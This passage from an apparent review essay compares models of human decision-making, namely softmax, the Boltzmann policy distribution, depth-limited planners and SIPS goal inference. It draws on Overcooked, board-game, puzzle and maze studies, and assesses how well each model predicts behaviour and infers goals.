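A smaller doubt is how accurately Laidlaw and Dragan computed the softmax policy. They could calculate it directly in the grid world, but for Overcooked their code trains it using PPO with a bonus for random actions. Any error in that approximation could lower the softmax model's measured performance.

### Standing still

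Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing. Many of them are probably due to the speed of the game. It runs 1,200 steps in three minutes, or about 0.15 seconds per step, and few people press keys that fast. A "stay" may therefore be a gap between two key presses rather than a decision to wait. A player who is only trying to maximise reward has little reason to stand still so often.

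An invented example shows how much this can distort the scores. Suppose that 60% of a player's actions are "stay", and that a model always gives "stay" a probability of 5%. When the player does something else, the model gives the correct action 60%. It predicts movement very well, but its cross-entropy is 2.0, which is worse than a random guess. A second model always gives "stay" 60% and divides the rest equally among the other five actions. It scores 1.3 without using any information about the state of the game.

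In an appendix, Laidlaw and Dragan repeat the comparison after dropping every step where the player's action was "stay" and removing "stay" from the models' predictions. They also test a transformer trained only on policies from the base distribution. This model can adapt to a player but has no information about the reward.

| Model | Trained on human play | Adapts during the episode | All actions | Without "stay" |
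|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | No | No | No better than chance | Improves, but trails cloning and the BPD |
| Base distribution without reward | No | Yes | Rivals cloning and the BPD | Poor |
| Behaviour cloning | Yes | No | Slightly ahead of the BPD | Cross-entropy similar to the BPD's, accuracy slightly higher |
| BPD with transformer | No | Yes | Close to cloning | Cross-entropy similar to cloning's, accuracy slightly lower |

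The model without a reward scored well when all actions were counted, largely because it kept predicting "stay". A good score in the main comparison is therefore poor evidence that a model predicts what people do when they act. The scores that exclude "stay" are better evidence, and the BPD still beats softmax on them. The same method fails on them without a reward, so the reward contributes to the BPD's predictions.

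Softmax's improvement means that it failed in the main comparison at least partly because it gave too little probability to standing still. Adding a fixed chance of doing nothing would have addressed this directly, but Laidlaw and Dragan did not include such a model.

With "stay" excluded, behaviour cloning ranked the player's actual action first slightly more often than the BPD did. Their cross-entropies were similar, so the BPD's probabilities must have compensated, for example by being lower for its top-ranked action when that action was wrong.

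### Other explanations for the result

To test whether learning from the player during the episode is enough for a model to do well, Laidlaw and Dragan started with an untrained network and updated it by behaviour cloning after every step. Like the BPD, this "online" version had no human data before the episode began. It generally did worse than both ordinary cloning and the BPD, especially when it received the raw game state instead of hand-designed features. Three minutes of play was evidently too little to learn from scratch, and the BPD's prior knowledge helped.

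The behaviour cloning baseline does not seem to have been unusually weak. It used hand-designed features, and a version without them did slightly worse. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until a discriminator has trouble telling its behaviour from human behaviour, had results similar to those of cloning or slightly worse.

Reducing z, the network's random inputs, from 1,000 numbers to 100 made the predictions from variational inference worse but left the transformer's unchanged. Even when Laidlaw and Dragan searched directly for values of z that gave a low cross-entropy on the human recordings, the smaller network predicted less accurately than the transformer. They say they do not know why, but suggest that the transformer may predict well for behaviour outside its training data.

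If the transformer can predict people whom none of the sampled policies closely resembles, its success shows that simulated players drawn from an approximate BPD are good training data for a predictor, but not that real players' policies are probable under the BPD. This distinction hardly matters to someone who only wants predictions, but it matters more for the psychological claim that people's policies follow the distribution.

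The evidence on α is also limited, because 0.2 was compared only with 1. The better predictions with 0.2 favour the assumption that people are consistent, but a comparison of two values isn't enough to determine which degree of consistency fits best.

### Playing with a simulated partner

A model of human behaviour can also serve as a training partner for an AI system that will work with people. Laidlaw and Dragan trained several AI players for Overcooked this way. One trained with the softmax policy, and others trained with partners drawn from the BPD, a new one for each episode. For comparison, they trained an AI player with a behaviour-cloned partner, a method called human-aware reinforcement learning, and also tested the cloned policy and the self-play policy as players.

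In the final test, the AI players worked with a "human proxy" rather than real people. The proxy was a network trained by behaviour cloning to imitate the held-out recordings. In earlier research, scores with such a proxy had correlated well with scores with real people. However, human-aware reinforcement learning may have had an advantage, because its practice partner was also trained by behaviour cloning.

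The AI players that had practised with the BPD scored consistently higher than the one that had practised with softmax. The comparison with human-aware reinforcement learning was less clear. Laidlaw and Dragan claim in their abstract that the BPD enables collaboration as well as imitation-based models do, but in the introduction they write only that it approaches those models' performance. They note that training with the BPD did not always give better results than training with the cloned model, for example in Forced Coordination. They suggest this may be because the BPD was less accurate on actions other than "stay".

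If people have lasting habits, an AI player that remembers its partner's actions should be able to adapt to those habits, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained versions with and without memory. Training a player with memory directly did not work well, so they gave it the internal state of a sequence network they had already trained to predict human actions. This made training more stable, and they also doubled the number of rounds. The two versions still scored about the same.

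They suspect that the difficulty of training is the cause. The proxy may be another reason, because it is a single network trained on the play of many people. It probably averages their habits and has fewer of the individual quirks that memory could help exploit. Test games also lasted about a minute, while the recordings lasted three.

An AI player without memory can't work out its partner's habits from past actions, so the memoryless version's advantage over the softmax-trained player must come from something else, most plausibly practice with a wide range of partners. Other methods also train AI players with varied partners. Laidlaw and Dragan discuss these methods but leave them out of the comparison, so it is unclear whether the BPD provides a better population of partners than those methods do.

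### Reward inference and later work

In all these experiments the reward was known. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that can't explain behaviour under a known reward will not recover the right reward from behaviour alone. They expect the BPD to infer rewards better because it predicts people better, but they leave testing this to future work. Their expectation is reasonable, but better prediction does not guarantee better reward inference, because a repeated choice may come from a habit or a preference, and a model that allows for strong habits has more ways to explain the same actions.

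The computation would also become harder, because a trained policy network represents the BPD for one reward function. An observer comparing several possible rewards would have to train a network for each, or design one that takes the reward as an additional input.

A limited search for the BPD by name found no independent replication or later test on human data, but it may have missed work from 2025 and 2026. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) proposes a simpler change to softmax, in which β varies from state to state, and presents only limited preliminary results. With this change, the model could represent a person who is careful in one place and careless in another. But as long as β is never negative, it would still not predict that a commuter will keep taking the longer road.

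More recent evidence on softmax comes from *AssistanceZero* (2025), which trains AI assistants to help build structures in Minecraft. The researchers trained assistants with eight models of the human builder and tested each assistant with all eight. The best assistants had trained with models that combine imitation of people with planning. These assistants increased the share of the structure that got built and reduced the number of actions the simulated builder had to take. The worst had trained with builder models optimised for reward through reinforcement learning. The researchers take this as a sign of the problem with treating people as rational or Boltzmann-rational. The result supports the criticism of softmax but does not show how well the BPD would have done in its place.

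## Planners that look only a few steps ahead

Per-action softmax and the Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD) both start from the true long-run value of what a person does and add noise. A depth-limited planner instead values each action by working out its consequences for a few steps, then ignoring the rest or making a quick guess about it. A person who plans this way can keep choosing a worse action because its first few steps look better. An observer who knows how many steps the person looks ahead can predict this mistake in advance, whereas one using the BPD has to see it first.

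### How the search works

A planner of this kind has a planning depth h, the number of steps ahead that it examines, and a heuristic value H(s), a quick estimate of how good the state s is. It chooses an action as follows:

1. Starting from the current state, it lists the available actions and the states they may lead to. It does the same from each new state until it is h actions deep. The result is a search tree.
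2. It gives a heuristic value to each state where the tree stops.
3. It works backwards from those states. At each earlier state, it adds the immediate reward of every action to the value of what follows, and keeps the highest total.
4. It compares the totals for the actions available now and chooses one.

In symbols, with d steps of search left,

V(s, 0) = H(s)

Q(s, a, d) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′, d − 1)]

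V(s, d) = max Q(s, a, d),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay, and the examples use γ = 1 except where they concern discounting. The choice depends on Q(s, a, h). Once h covers the whole task, Q(s, a, h) equals the true value Q*(s, a).

Suppose that action L gives −1 now and +10 at the next step, while R gives +2 now and then nothing. Their full values are 9 and 2, so per-action softmax with β = 1 chooses R 0.09% of the time. A depth-1 planner with the same β and a heuristic value of zero compares −1 with 2 and chooses R 95% of the time. Softmax on the full values cannot reproduce this rate, because it chooses the worse action at most 50% of the time for any non-negative β. If the depth-1 planner faces the same choice ten times, it chooses R every time with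 a probability of 62%.

A depth limit can explain a repeated mistake only if the worse option looks better within the steps the person examines. For example, it could explain why a commuter keeps taking a longer road whose first stretch is fast. But if the model treats taking a road as a single action whose reward includes the whole journey time, even a depth-1 planner compares the two roads correctly.

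The usual planning method in a two-player game, minimax search, assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the planner, so it passes back the lowest value on the opponent's turns and the highest on the planner's. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares minimax with a "myopic" rule, which scores the board straight after the planner's move, and with a weighted average of the two. For example, move A might lead to a board with a score of 5, which the opponent's possible replies change to 1 or 6. Move B might lead to a score of 3, which the replies change to 2 or 4. The myopic rule compares 5 with 3, and a softmax with β = 1 then picks A 88% of the time. Minimax compares 1 with 2, so the same softmax picks A only 27% of the time. With equal weights, the average gives 3 for A and 2.5 for B, and the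 softmax picks A 62% of the time.

### Ignoring, estimating, discounting and pruning

A depth-1 planner stops calculating after one step, but it can still take the future into account through its heuristic value, which represents what the person believes about everything after that point. If the heuristic value for the state after L is 5, the planner values L at 4 and R at 2, and chooses R only 12% of the time. If the heuristic value is 10, it makes the same choices as a planner that examines both steps.

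Setting the heuristic value to zero is also an assumption about the future, and it can be an optimistic one. In the walk to work, it means that the rest of the journey takes no time. A depth-1 planner would compare the 12 minutes of the main road with the 4 minutes it takes to reach the fork in the park. At β = 0.5 she would enter the park 98% of the time. Entering the park happens to be the best choice, but she would do so just as often if both paths from the fork took 20 minutes.

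Discounting and pruning can also make a person choose R. Someone who discounts knows about the +10 but gives it less weight because it comes later. Someone who prunes stops examining a branch once it looks bad, and may search much further along other branches. The table shows how often each kind of planner would choose R if L had different rewards, with β = 1, γ = 0.1 for the discounter, and a pruner that stops after any loss.

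| Planner | L gives −1, then +10 | L gives −1, then +100 | L gives 0, then +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines and counts everything | 0.09% | Practically 0% | 0.03% |
| Depth 1, heuristic value of zero | 95% | 95% | 88% |
| Discounts | 88% | 0.09% | 73% |
| Prunes after a loss | 95% | 95% | 0.03% |

Raising the later reward to 100 changes the discounter's choice but not that of a depth-1 planner, who never sees the reward. Removing the initial loss changes the pruner's choice almost completely. It therefore takes a few well-chosen kinds of decision to tell these planners apart.

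Discounting can also represent a search that stops at random. Suppose a person continues looking ahead with probability γ after each step, and otherwise treats everything later as worth zero. Along a single path with no further choices, the average value she calculates equals the discounted value. A fitted discount factor may therefore measure how often someone stops looking ahead, rather than how little she cares about later rewards.

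Most bounded planners still end in a softmax, which now uses the planner's own estimates:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a, h)).

The planner is more likely to choose actions that look better to it, even when they are actually worse. The softmax produces errors that are independent of each other, and the depth limit produces errors that recur whenever the person faces the same decision.

### Evidence that people cut their plans short

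*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys et al., 2012) describes a task with six states and two possible moves in each. Every move led to a fixed next state and brought a fixed gain or loss. After volunteers had learned the moves, they saw a starting state and the number of moves they had to make, and tried to earn as much as possible. With eight moves there are 256 possible sequences, and the best one might begin with a large loss.

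One rival model evaluated every sequence to the end and applied a softmax, which amounts to per-action softmax in this task. A second stopped searching at each step with a constant probability. A third was more likely to stop right after a large loss. The choices supported the third model. Participants tended to avoid sequences with a large early loss even when later gains more than made up for it, and they continued to do so when this lost them a great deal overall.

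Huys and colleagues still found pruning after allowing for the possibility that people dislike losses more than they like gains, which could also explain avoiding a path that starts with a loss. The two explanations can be separated because a large enough later gain always outweighs a dislike of losses, but its size makes no difference to someone who prunes the path before reaching it. In the L and R example, a person who sees the +10 but counts losses double would give L a value of 8 and still prefer it. She would have to count the loss eight times over before L became no better than R.

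People also appear to use experience to fill in the part of the future that they don't examine. Keramati and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, studied a three-stage task in which actions had usual and unusual outcomes. If an unusual outcome led to a reward, a person who relied on habit would repeat the same action, while a person who planned would work out which action usually led to the rewarded place, and might switch. Having three stages also made it possible to look for people who planned part of the way and then relied on values learned from past rewards.

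A mixture of planning depths described the participants' choices, including plans that used habitual values to estimate what came after their last step. Planning became shallower when participants had less time, so depth is not a fixed trait. These results support depth-limited search with an informative heuristic value over both complete planning and search that ignores everything beyond its cut-off. The depth a person settles on depends on how much time and effort further thinking would take and how much it would improve the choice.

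### Practice and depth in board games

Larger games give people more opportunity to plan deeply. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden et al., 2023) used a version of four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns, in which players may place pieces on any empty square. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions (Holton, van Opheusden et al., 2025, *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*), too many for anyone to search completely.

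The model of a player consists mainly of a heuristic value and a search. The heuristic value is a weighted sum of simple features: two connected pieces that could still become four in a row, two unconnected ones, three in a row, four in a row, and closeness to the centre. The opponent's features count against the player, and each feature's weight depends on whose turn it is. The "best-first" search repeatedly extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides. It drops moves whose value falls too far below that of the best move, and it stops with a fixed probability after each extension.

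The model puts noise inside the search instead of applying a softmax at the end. The planner adds random errors to its evaluations, sometimes overlooks a feature, and occasionally makes a random move. It ignores an overlooked feature throughout that search, so a player who fails to notice three in a row misjudges many lines of play at once, although she may notice it on her next turn. These errors are less independent than those of per-action softmax, but they do not persist like the habits in the BPD.

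Holton and colleagues calculate each person's planning depth from the fitted model rather than fitting it directly. They run the model ten times on each of 5,482 positions from real games, record the length of the line of play that looks best, and average these lengths. The result depends on when the search stops, which moves it drops and how the person weighs the features.

Chen and colleagues, summarising earlier results, report that people playing this game plan an estimated four to six plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player), and that more expert players plan further. They also report that the model with tree search consistently predicted people's moves better than a myopic one. Van Opheusden and colleagues found the increase with expertise both in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app. They also tested the model against response times and eye movements, which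 makes it less likely that the tree search fits people's moves only because it is flexible.

Holton and colleagues later used the model to describe the effects of brain damage. They had 10 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, 8 with damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people play 40 games each against computer opponents. The ventromedial patients played worse than both other groups. In the fitted models, this was due to shallower planning and more overlooked features. The groups were small, and it may be hard to separate these causes in a player who does badly. The researchers also tested larger groups on a much simpler two-step task, and found no difference in behaviour between the groups and little sign of planning in any of them. A task that requires little planning may therefore be a poor measure of how deeply someone can plan.

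Beginners seem to search much less. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, created 121 board games in which players place pieces on a grid. The games differed in board size, the number of pieces needed in a row, which directions counted, and whether completing a row won or lost the game. In one experiment, 302 people played each other at tic-tac-toe and 40 of the new games. Each person played tic-tac-toe and five of the new games, once each.

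The "Intuitive Gamer" model looks only at the board after the player's own next move. It scores each move by how far it extends a line that could still win, how far it blocks the opponent's lines, and how close it is to the centre, then applies a softmax to the scores. Collins and colleagues compared it with random play and with an "Expert Gamer", a generalised version of the four-in-a-row model that searches to a depth of about five. Over 9,892 moves, the one-step model's average log-likelihood per move was 0.51 higher than the Expert's and 0.68 higher than random play's, so it typically gave the real move about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert did and about twice the probability that random play did.

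On the board used for four-in-a-row, the one-step model evaluates about 27 positions per move and the Expert about 13,700, according to the supplement to the preprint of *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The number of positions a planner examines is its planning budget, which is different from its depth. Examining every sequence of five moves from an empty board of this size would take over 45 million positions. The Expert reaches a similar depth with far fewer because it follows only the most promising sequences.

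These results alone do not show that searching deeper makes predictions worse. The Expert also has a more elaborate heuristic, which sums features over the whole board. Because its softmax has the same fixed β of 1, larger differences between its values make its predictions more confident, which may partly explain its lower accuracy. Collins and colleagues tried to limit this problem by mixing each model with random play and by varying the softmax in a further analysis. The one-step model remained the main component for most settings.

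In a comparison that better isolates the effect of depth, the preprint by Collins and colleagues kept the one-step heuristic but added the opponent's most likely reply and half the value of the player's best move after that. This depth-3 model predicted people's moves slightly less well than the one-step model, though it often did better than the Expert. The one-step model's advantage largely disappeared near the end of games. People may find it easier to look ahead when fewer moves are possible, or they may try harder because the result is close.

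The evidence on moves therefore favours very shallow planning by beginners, but the margin over moderately deeper planning is small. The added term also changes the scale of the values, and because β was kept the same, this may account for part of the difference. The result was clearer in another experiment, in which 238 people judged how likely each player was to win before anyone had played. Simulated games with the one-step model explained 81% of the variance in their average judgments, compared with 65% for the Expert and 60% for a nearly optimal player. The depth-3 version also did distinctly worse than the one-step model on these judgments.

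### Whether depth follows the demands of the problem

A model that gives each person a single planning depth would predict their behaviour poorly if people can plan further when they need to. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they can, using puzzles on a phone. Players had 60 seconds to draw a path through a grid that collected every gem without visiting any point twice, and they earned more points for finishing sooner. They could undo part of a path, but the analysis used only what they did before their first correction, as a sign of their initial plan. It covered the 65 of 160 recruits who attempted at least 80 of the 90 puzzles.

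Eluchans and colleagues simulated eight planners with depths from 1 to 8. Depth is the number of gems in the current plan, and reaching one gem can take several steps on the grid. A depth-1 planner takes the shortest path to the nearest gem and then plans again. A depth-5 planner finds the shortest path through five gems before it moves. Some puzzles lead a shallow planner into a dead end, so the researchers could label each puzzle with the minimum depth needed to solve it.

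They simulated each planner 500 times on each puzzle and compared the number of gems it collected with the number people collected. In every group of puzzles, the planner with the smallest sufficient depth was most often the best fit. A planner that always used this depth also fitted significantly better than any fixed-depth planner. The result held for larger and smaller boards and for gems with higher and lower rewards.

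The comparison method may explain part of the result. People who solve a puzzle that requires depth 5 will not resemble planners of depth 1 to 4, which cannot solve it. This rules out planning that is too shallow, but the number of gems collected is weaker evidence against planning deeper than necessary. The largest puzzles had eight gems, so a depth-8 planner always plans for all of them. Without noise, it never reaches a dead end, so even a few human failures count heavily against it.

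A further analysis with noisy planners makes this concern more serious. Eluchans and colleagues compared softmax with a simpler rule, ε-greedy choice, in which the planner makes a random move with probability ε and otherwise follows its plan. The ε-greedy planner fitted better than softmax on all the puzzles, and the fitted noise was higher for puzzles that required deeper planning. The planner with the smallest sufficient depth still fitted better than planners with fixed depths from 1 to 7, but it was no longer distinguishable from one with a fixed depth of 8. Trying to plan the whole route every time, with more slips on harder puzzles, would therefore explain these data about as well as adjusting planning depth to the puzzle.

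In these puzzles, ε-greedy choice was better than softmax at representing the mistakes that a bounded planner left unexplained. Unlike softmax, it chooses among possible slips without regard to how bad they are.

### Why the estimates of depth differ

The studies do not measure depth in the same unit, and they test people with different amounts of practice:

| Study | Task and experience | One unit of depth | Estimated depth |
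|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | New board games, each played once | One player's move | About 1, with deeper search nearly as good late in the game |
| Van Opheusden and colleagues | Four-in-a-row, at several levels of skill | One player's move | 4 to 6, rising with expertise |
| Eluchans and colleagues | New puzzles on a fully visible map | One gem | 1 to 8, usually matching what the puzzle required |

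Estimates of planning depth can vary widely even within chess, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing the task and how depth was measured. Eluchans and colleagues cite classic work in which top players looked ahead 3.6 to 5.4 moves on average, and another study in which grandmasters looked ahead 13.8.

Beginners in the new games appear to search less than players of four-in-a-row, probably in part because they have had less practice. Someone who knows a game can recognise patterns quickly, which makes it easier to follow a line of play for several moves. In support of this explanation, Collins and colleagues found that the one-step model fitted relatively poorly in tic-tac-toe, which most people already know. But it also fitted poorly in some unusual games, such as those in which completing a row loses, so inexperience cannot be the only factor in how well it fits. The heuristic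 may be wrong for such games. The two studies also used different models, which may explain some of the difference in apparent search.

The task also affects how much people can plan and how much they need to. In a puzzle with a visible map and no opponent, a player can trace one path through several gems, whereas in a board game each possible reply by the opponent creates another branch.

A fitted depth describes the search that affects a person's choices, which may be shallower than the search she carries out. Chen and colleagues could examine this difference in language models, which write out possible lines of play before choosing a move in four-in-a-row. The written search reached average maximum depths of 1.0 to 3.5 plies, depending on the model. For every language model tested, however, the myopic rule predicted the chosen moves better than a rule that used the whole written tree.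 People leave no such record, so researchers have to infer their search from their moves, sometimes with help from response times or eye movements.

### How a better heuristic can replace deeper search

The estimated depth also depends on the heuristic that the modeller chooses. Take any planner with depth h and heuristic value H. Give a second planner a depth of 1 and a new heuristic value H′(s) = V(s, h − 1), which is the value that the first planner would calculate for s with h − 1 steps of search left. The second planner's value for an action is

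Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′, h − 1)] = Q(s, a, h).

For any given action, the two planners compute the same value, so their choice probabilities are identical at every β. If the heuristic can be any function, no amount of choice data can distinguish deep search from shallow search with a good heuristic.

Suppose that four in a row wins and the opponent will complete a row on the next turn unless the player blocks it. A planner that scores only wins and losses must search to depth 2 to detect the threat. The Intuitive Gamer, a one-step model of play in new board games, needs only depth 1 because its heuristic rewards blocking. The block scores 2⁴ = 16 points, while a move that connects two of the player's own pieces scores 2² = 4. With the smaller terms for other lines and closeness to the centre included, the block still leads by roughly 12 points, so with β = 1 the softmax chooses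 it almost every time. Completing the player's own row of four would score 32 points.

When Collins and colleagues removed either the reward for building lines or the reward for blocking them from the heuristic, the model predicted people's moves much less well. The study therefore supports a combination of shallow search and a heuristic that already accounts for some of the opponent's threats. It does not show that beginners consider only the immediate effects of a move.

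The gem puzzles may contain an example of the same thing. Eluchans and colleagues found that when people had a choice of routes, they preferred to pass through points with many connections to other well-connected points, even when these were not on the shortest path. A measure based on shortest paths described the chosen points worse than any of the six alternatives, including random choice. Staying in well-connected areas is a simple way to avoid dead ends, so people who did this could solve some puzzles while planning fewer gems ahead than the simulated planners had to.

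Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by restricting the heuristic. The model of four-in-a-row allows only a few kinds of pattern and gives each the same weight everywhere on the board, so a complicated sequence of threats is hard to represent without search. But the estimated depth then depends on the list of patterns, which is an assumption about what players know. If skilled players recognise a pattern missing from the list, the fitted model may represent that knowledge as extra search.

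Changing the task can provide better evidence than fitting more choices from the same one. Suppose one person examines both steps of L and R, while another looks one step ahead and has learned from experience that the state after L is worth 10. Both choose L almost every time. If they are then told that the +10 is no longer available, the first person calculates that L is now worth −1 and switches to R. The second keeps choosing L until she revises her estimate. The two models therefore make very different predictions immediately after the announcement, even though their predictions were the same before it.

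## Planners that search briefly, commit to a partial plan and replan

A depth-limited planner searches before every action, but people often work out several steps and carry them out before thinking further. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model such a person as an agent that searches briefly, follows the partial plan it has found, and searches again when that plan ends. They built the model to infer goals from behaviour, so their tests mostly measure how well it identifies goals rather than how well it predicts the next action.

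### The replanning agent

The agent has a goal, such as collecting a particular gem in a maze. Whenever it has no planned action for the current state, it makes a new plan:

1. It draws a planning budget b at random, which is the largest number of states it will examine.
2. It searches from the current state with a noisy version of A* search, a standard algorithm for finding short routes.
3. It stops when it reaches the goal or runs out of budget, and keeps the path to the last state it selected.
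4. It follows this path without further search until the path ends or leads to a state the plan did not cover.

A* keeps a list of states it knows how to reach and repeatedly examines the one with the lowest estimated total cost,

f(s) = c(s) − H(s),

where c(s) is the cost of getting to s, and the heuristic value H(s) is minus the estimated cost of the rest of the journey. Ordinary A* always takes the state with the lowest f. The noisy version picks s with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/ν), where ν is the amount of search noise.

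The budget follows a negative binomial distribution. After examining each state, the agent records a failure with probability 1 − q, and it stops searching at the r-th failure. With r = 2 and q = 0.95, the values that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used most, it examines 38 states on average. It examines ten states or fewer in about 12% of searches, and more than a hundred in 3%.

Their main tests set the search noise at 0.1, low enough to have little effect. On an open grid, a step away from the goal raises f by 2, so the search favours the better state by a factor of e²⁰. The agent's mistakes therefore come mostly from small budgets and misleading heuristic values. In the mazes, the heuristic H measures distance and ignores locked doors, so a square beside a locked door looks close to the gem behind it even if the agent has no key, and a short search may stop there.

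The heuristic value also guides the agent when no reward is nearby. Only the gem brings a reward in these mazes, so a depth-limited planner with a heuristic value of zero would be indifferent between all its moves until the gem was within h steps.

### One planning error, many consistent actions

Suppose a player is standing in a corridor. A yellow gem lies ten squares to the right. A blue gem lies behind a locked door four squares to the right, and the key to that door is on the left.

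A replanning agent that wants the yellow gem walks right. One that wants the blue gem should first go left for the key, but with a small search budget it may head right, straight for the door. Suppose this happens 20% of the time. The agent then takes all four steps of its mistaken plan before it searches again, finds that it needs the key and turns back.

Per-action softmax treats the same four steps as four separate errors. If each step carries a penalty of 1, a step in the wrong direction lowers the total reward by 2, because the player has to undo it. With β = 1 and only two moves available, the player makes this error 12% of the time at each square. A player who wants the blue gem therefore has about a one in 5,000 chance of taking four steps to the right.

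The table shows the probability an observer would assign to the player wanting the blue gem, starting from even odds. The figures for the replanning agent are based on an assumed one-in-a-thousand chance that a player heading for the yellow gem turns back for some unrelated reason.

| What the observer has seen | Softmax | Replanning agent |
|---|---|---|
| One step right | 12% | 17% |
| Four steps right | 0.03% | 17% |
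| Four steps right, one back | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| Four steps right, four back | 50% | 99.5% |

Under the softmax model, the observer's belief depends only on the number of steps in each direction. A player who wants the yellow gem undoes the last step 12% of the time, so turning back changes that belief only slightly, and it takes four steps back to return to even odds. Under the replanning model, the three steps after the first step right add no evidence because they follow from the same plan. Turning back is strong evidence for the blue gem because a player heading for the yellow one has almost no reason to do it.

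The error lasts only as long as the plan. If the player returned to the same corridor the next day, she would draw a new budget, and her chance of starting to the right four days in a row would be one in 625. Unlike the BPD, the model does not represent a stable habit unless the heuristic value is so misleading that almost any budget leads to the same mistake.

### Inferring goals and plans together

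An observer sees the player's moves but not her goal, her budgets or her plans, and these have too many possible combinations to consider one by one. So Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), the inference method that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues developed for this model, uses a limited number of weighted guesses, called particles, each of which combines one possible goal with one possible plan.

1. SIPS draws the particles' goals from a prior distribution and gives all the particles the same weight.
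2. At each time step, it moves every particle's simulated player one step along its plan. If a plan has run out, it draws a budget and searches for an extension.
3. It multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observed state, given the simulated one.
4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, it replaces the set with copies drawn in proportion to weight.
5. It then proposes changes to the particles, such as a different goal near the player's current position, or a new plan from around the moment when the simulated and real players parted. An acceptance rule, Metropolis–Hastings, keeps these changes from distorting the probabilities.

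The probability of a goal is the total weight of the particles that contain it. With the settings used in the mazes, being one square off divides a particle's weight by about 3,000, and being wrong about whether the player holds a key divides it by 19.

SIPS has to search only when a plan runs out, so most time steps take little computation. A softmax observer needs the value of every action for every possible goal before it can interpret the first move.

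Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate SIPS with mazes that have three gems, and keys that each open only one door. In one maze, the player wants the blue gem, which requires two keys. She picks up one key, walks past another and opens the first door. SIPS then gives the yellow gem the highest probability, because a player who wanted the blue gem would have done better to take both keys first. When she turns back for the second key, the probability shifts sharply to blue. The softmax observer still gives yellow a high probability.

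In another maze, the player makes a mistake that she can't undo. She takes a key, walks past the door to the red gem and uses the key on the first door on the way to the blue gem, without collecting the two other keys she needs. Under SIPS, red becomes unlikely when she passes its door, and blue becomes the most likely goal around the time she opens the wrong door. Under the softmax model, red remains the most likely goal throughout. Once the key is gone, she can't reach any of the gems, so every action has the same value for every goal and the softmax model's goal probabilities stop changing.

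### Human judgments and recovered goals

To see whether people interpret such behaviour in the same way, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed volunteers ten maze trajectories and asked every six steps which gem the player wanted. Six of the trajectories contained detours or failures. The volunteers' average judgments correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with softmax. This was a pilot study, with eight people according to the main text and five according to the supplement, and they chose the trajectories to show the kind of mistake the replanning agent makes.

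The softmax baseline also had an unusual reward, which may explain part of the gap. Reaching the gem was worth 1, discounted by 10% per step, and β was 5 in the comparisons with people. For a player ten steps from the gem, a step towards it is worth 0.39 and a step away 0.31. If these are the only two moves available, softmax predicts a step away 41% of the time. A cost for each step, or a higher β, would have made the predicted player move towards the gem more often.

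A larger set of tests measured how often each method ranked the true goal first. The tests covered a small taxi world, the mazes, a game of spelling words with lettered blocks, and a simulated attack on computer servers. The usual way of calculating the softmax values failed in the larger domains, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues added a version that concentrated the calculation on the states in the test trajectories. An observer could not do this in practice, because they would need the trajectories in advance.

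| Domain (possible goals) | SIPS, after a quarter | Softmax with trajectories, after a quarter | SIPS, after three quarters | Softmax with trajectories, after three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 53% | 42% | 67% | 86% |
| Mazes (3) | 74% | 44% | 74% | 80% |
| Lettered blocks (5) | 78% | 73% | 91% | 96% |
| Server attack (20) | 65% | 94% | 87% | 100% |

SIPS was more accurate early on in three of the four domains. By the third quarter, softmax with advance access to the trajectories ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in all four, though it was less confident. In the server domain, softmax always ranked the true goal first at that point but gave it an average probability of only 53%, compared with 87% for SIPS.

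SIPS saved a lot of computation in some domains. In the mazes, it visited about 2,100 states per problem, compared with 10,000 for softmax with the trajectories and 250,000 for softmax without them. But softmax with the trajectories was faster in the other three domains, and the taxi world, with 125 states, is small enough for softmax to solve directly.

The test data combined optimal trajectories with non-optimal ones, which the replanning agent generated with the same parameters that SIPS assumed. Exact inference under the true model should rank the right goal first at least as often, on average, as any other method with the same information. Yet by the third quarter, SIPS was behind softmax on the non-optimal data in every domain except the lettered blocks. SIPS may have fallen behind because it used only ten particles per goal and left out the proposed changes to particles, because softmax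 was given advance information, or by chance.

Plan recognition as planning, a simpler method that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapted from work by Ramírez and Geffner, puts no limit on planning. In this method, a plan's probability falls exponentially with how much longer it is than the shortest plan for the same goal. It was generally the most accurate method, ranking the true goal first by the third quarter in every case except the non-optimal mazes, where it did so 83% of the time, against 70% for SIPS. But it needed up to 30 times as much computing per step, and it can't explain the actions of someone who makes their goal unreachable, because it assumes that every goal can always still be reached. Most of the test domains didn't allow such failures.

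To test SIPS on human behaviour, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked five people to solve 15 mazes and 15 block problems each, with a stated goal every time. By the third quarter of a recording, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79% of the mazes and 73% of the block problems, compared with 33% and 20% for guessing. They do not report how softmax did on the same recordings. They also say that they saved a sequence once the player had reached the goal, which may have excluded the irreversible failures that the replanning agent explains best. The results show that SIPS can infer human players' goals, but they are not evidence that it describes the players better than softmax does.

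### Confused goals and slips of the hand

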